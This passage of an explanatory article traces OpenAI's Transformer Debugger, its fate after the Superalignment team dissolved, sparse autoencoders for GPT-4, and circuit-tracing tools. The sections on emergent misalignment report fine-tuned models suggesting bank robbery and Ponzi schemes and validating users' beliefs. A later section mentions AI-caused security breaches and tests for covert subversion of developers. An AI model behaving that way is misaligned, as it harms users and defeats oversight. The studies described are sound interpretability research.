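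Given the finding about extreme activations, a neuron's label in TDB is probably more trustworthy when the neuron's activation on the prompt is near the top of its usual range. A weakly active neuron might still rank high if its output happens to line up with the difference between the two tokens, but its label may do little to explain that ranking.

Tigges and colleagues also try to capture a neuron's effects, which the automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron missed. To do this, they study which components drive a neuron and which use its output. TDB lets a user trace such connections for one prompt, but its labels are not based on them.

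It is unclear how much of this applies to GPT-2 small. Unlike GPT-2's neurons, those in the newer Qwen models have a gate, a second signal that multiplies their output. Cammarata's own work on image models suggests that such design choices can matter a great deal. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of them were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. GPT-2 small's neurons might be similarly hard to interpret, in which case better explanations would be of limited help. Or they might be fairly readable, and GPT-4 might have described them badly in 2023. Running the tests from Tigges and colleagues on GPT-2 small would help settle this.

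Until someone does, a user has reason to try both views and ablate whatever seems important in either. Agreement between them is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations because the SAE learned to reconstruct the output of the same MLP block, and a language model wrote the labels for both.

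## What happened to it after the Superalignment team dissolved?

OpenAI stopped updating TDB's public code within three months of releasing it in March 2024. In mid-May, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken second place to products at the company, and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The last code push was about three weeks later, on June 4, according to Ecosyste.ms.

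No public source says that the dissolution caused the halt. At least one contributor was still working on the code afterward. Around the time of the last push, Dupré la Tour proposed adding TopK, a component of a new kind of sparse autoencoder that OpenAI presented in a paper that same week. This was probably the final change, although Ecosyste.ms' *openai/transformer-debugger issues and pull requests* lists the proposal only as "closed", which could mean accepted or rejected. OpenAI may also have had no plans to maintain the tool. According to SourcePulse, a directory of code repositories, the code from the 2023 neuron-explanation project had gone at least two years without an update by early 2026, which would put its last change before the dissolution.

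As of April 2025, OpenAI had not archived the TDB repository, which would have made it read-only. Nine issues were open, the same number as about five months earlier. Several concerned basic operation. One user could not download the model checkpoints from OpenAI's cloud storage, another could not connect the viewer to the server, and a third got errors when requesting data on attention heads. The checkpoint problem was reported after Tillman had changed the storage paths to work without a password, and that issue was still open. It is unclear whether the files still load, which is worth checking before trying to run TDB because the server depends on them.

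Users also asked whether TDB could work with other models, including the speech recognition model Whisper. By early 2026, SourcePulse listed Transformer Debugger with 4,110 stars, only 35 more than in April 2025, and no new issues or proposed changes in the previous thirty days. TransformerLens, a general code library for the same kind of research, had fewer stars but had received an update the day before.

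### Sparse autoencoders for GPT-4

TopK came from a project that scaled sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from small models to GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Five of the nine authors had contributed to TDB. The paper credits the work to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", although OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team by the time the paper came out.

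Earlier SAEs kept the number of active latents low by penalizing their total activity, which also makes the active ones too weak. Suppose that a single latent with a direction of length one should have an activation of 3. Training minimizes $(3-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent settles at 2.5. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest latents for each activation vector:

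$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big)$$

The researcher now chooses the number of active latents directly, and nothing pushes their values toward zero.

Many latents in large SAEs also stopped activating during training and never recovered. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of the team's tests, which wasted most of the dictionary. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that used dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error. In the 16-million-latent SAE, only 7% were dead.

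With the reconstruction in place of its real activations, GPT-4 still predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. An explanation built only from latents could therefore miss a good deal of what the model was doing. Gao and colleagues preferred this comparison to a common measure by which the reconstruction preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. That measure's baseline is a model with its residual stream set to zero, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well.

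They also found a flaw in the 2023 scoring method that would affect TDB's labels even if the simulator worked perfectly. The score rewarded explanations for covering the cases where a latent was active much more than it penalized them for being too broad. For example, one latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" scored well even though it also covers many texts where the latent is inactive. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their latents become more specific. Checking for excessive breadth with GPT-4 took too much computation, so the team mostly used a less demanding method that describes each latent as a set of short word patterns.

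The GPT-4 SAE covered a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, so researchers could use it to study what the model represented there but not to trace how earlier layers had produced those representations. Gao and colleagues released their code in a separate repository, along with SAEs for GPT-2 small and a viewer for browsing the latents.

### Finding the causes of misaligned behavior

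Dupré la Tour and Mossing later used SAEs in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) to study why a model's character could change across many unrelated conversations, whereas TDB explains one choice between two tokens. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training it on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

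To look for a cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation increased most. They then steered the model with each one, adding its direction to the activations at every token. Ten latents had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

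The team could sometimes use the toxic persona latent to predict that a training procedure would cause misalignment before tests of the model's answers detected any. Further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by the insecure code. The researchers interpreted the ten latents by combining their own reading with explanations from OpenAI's o3 model, generated with the 2023 method that TDB also uses.

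But a latent can become more active after fine-tuning without causing the bad behavior, and a latent that does cause it may not stand out. The approach also needs a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) addressed both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* by using attribution, the gradient-based estimate that TDB uses to rank components.

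They sampled a misaligned model several times on the same prompt and paired an answer $C$ that showed the bad behavior with an answer $C'$ that did not. For each latent $i$, they estimated how much the log-probability of each answer would fall if the latent's contribution were set to its average level. The latent's score was the difference between the two estimates:

$$S_i = \operatorname{mean}\big[\delta_i(C) - \delta_i(C')\big]$$

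Here $\delta_i$ is the estimated fall, and the mean is over the prompt's tokens and all the pairs. The quantity to explain is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, which extends TDB's logit difference from single tokens to whole answers. A latent that makes both answers more likely by the same amount scores zero. TDB treats a latent at each token as a separate node, while the new method averages over tokens and prompts to reduce the influence of any one example.

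Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two misaligned models. One had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of answers from the first and 148 from the second. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference and compared them with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

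Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the latents by steering. They subtracted each latent from the misaligned model to see whether its behavior improved, added it to the aligned model to see whether its behavior got worse, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the model, and their average effect was larger than that of latents chosen by difference in activation. They point out that this is expected because attribution, unlike difference in activation, selects for causal influence.

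Steering is an imperfect test of what caused the original answers. Adding a latent to an aligned model shows the latent can produce the behavior. Subtracting it from the misaligned model is more informative, because an improvement suggests the behavior depended on the latent. The scores use only activations on the prompt, so the method could miss a latent that first became active partway through an answer. Like TDB's attribution scores, the method also has the weakness of assuming a constant slope.

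The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also had the strongest effect when used to steer the model toward either behavior, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure must mean percentage points, since the model had shown no misalignment before. The output tokens closest to the latent's direction included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" latent.

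That name was based partly on the latent's effects. When GPT-5 was given only the texts that most activated the latent, it described them as long-form political argument on subjects such as civic policy and ideological conflict. When it was given the answers that steering produced, it described them as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric. TDB's labels, like the first description, are based only on activating texts. A user who saw "political argumentation" next to this latent might well have dismissed it as irrelevant to bad health advice.

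These studies share authors and techniques with TDB, but there is no public evidence that any of the studies used TDB's code, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not cite the tool. The proposed TopK change applied the newer SAE work to TDB.

### Where the contributors went

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue working on alignment. Saunders had left OpenAI before the tool's release. Mossing and Dupré la Tour were still publishing at OpenAI in December 2025, more than eighteen months after the team dissolved. Mossing's profile at MATS, a research training program, now lists Mossing as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, interested in simple, practical methods for making models safer.

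Cammarata went to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata is listed as an author of a May 2025 Goodfire post on image models, which the company links to in *announcing our 50m series a*. In 2026, Cammarata's research on neurons interested OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

That interest arose during talks about a possible acquisition or partnership. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that some of the talks took place in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. No acquisition followed. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* instead announced an arrangement with Goodfire and three other organizations.

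Under this arrangement, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyze OpenAI's models. The stated aim is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra interpretability work but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. A comparison with the other assessors supports this, because Goodfire's assignment is closer to helping OpenAI's researchers debug their models. Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and publish two reports. METR will set its own priorities in searching for misaligned behavior within an agreed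 training run.

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its researchers have, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Even this access would let Goodfire study current models during training, far more than an outside user could do with TDB and GPT-2 small.

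### Attribution graphs

Outside researchers can now trace a prediction through a model with Circuit Tracer, an open-source library that participants in Anthropic's fellowship program released in 2025. They can also run the method in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode describe both tools in a 2025 review. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

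Circuit Tracer produces an attribution graph, a map of the connections between all the latents active on one prompt. These latents usually come from transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active latents. Replacing every MLP block with transcoders gives a simplified copy of the model, with an error term at each point to make up the difference from the original.

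The program also freezes the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original run. Within this copy, each latent's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, the input tokens and the error terms, plus a constant. The program calculates these contributions for the whole network and removes the less important ones, leaving a graph that a person can read.

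For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model shows latents for "Dallas" activating latents for "Texas", which then activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". A TDB user would have had to find both paths by hand.

| | TDB | Circuit Tracer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a circuit | The user picks nodes and traces upstream from each | The program builds a graph of the whole prompt for the user to interpret |
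| Units | Neurons, attention heads or SAE latents | Mainly transcoder latents |
| Connections | Estimates for the original model | Exact sums within a simplified copy |
| Why a head attends to a token | The user can trace the causes | The original method leaves this out |
| Models | GPT-2 small in the public release | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion) and a small Llama model |

TDB keeps one clear advantage in that it can trace why a head attends to one token rather than another. The original graphs freeze the attention weights, so they can show that a head moved information from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John". A graph would leave out most of what the S-inhibition heads do. Researchers have proposed an extension that covers attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models by the time of the review.

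Lindsey and colleagues list other limitations. In many graphs, the error terms are so large that they block the important paths. Transcoders can also break up structures that the model uses as a whole. For example, there is evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition show something like a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of inputs. Each graph also describes only one prompt, a limitation TDB shares, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

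Goodfire's work on GPT-2 shows how much the choice of units can affect the explanation of a model's behavior. The researchers used a graph to study how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some latents were active only when the starting year ended in a number near 11, and they promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another latent promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task. This explanation differed somewhat from an earlier one based on the model's own components, probably because training transcoders to use few latents at a time encourages narrow latents like these. TDB users who switch from neurons to SAE latents may see a similar change in the circuit they find.
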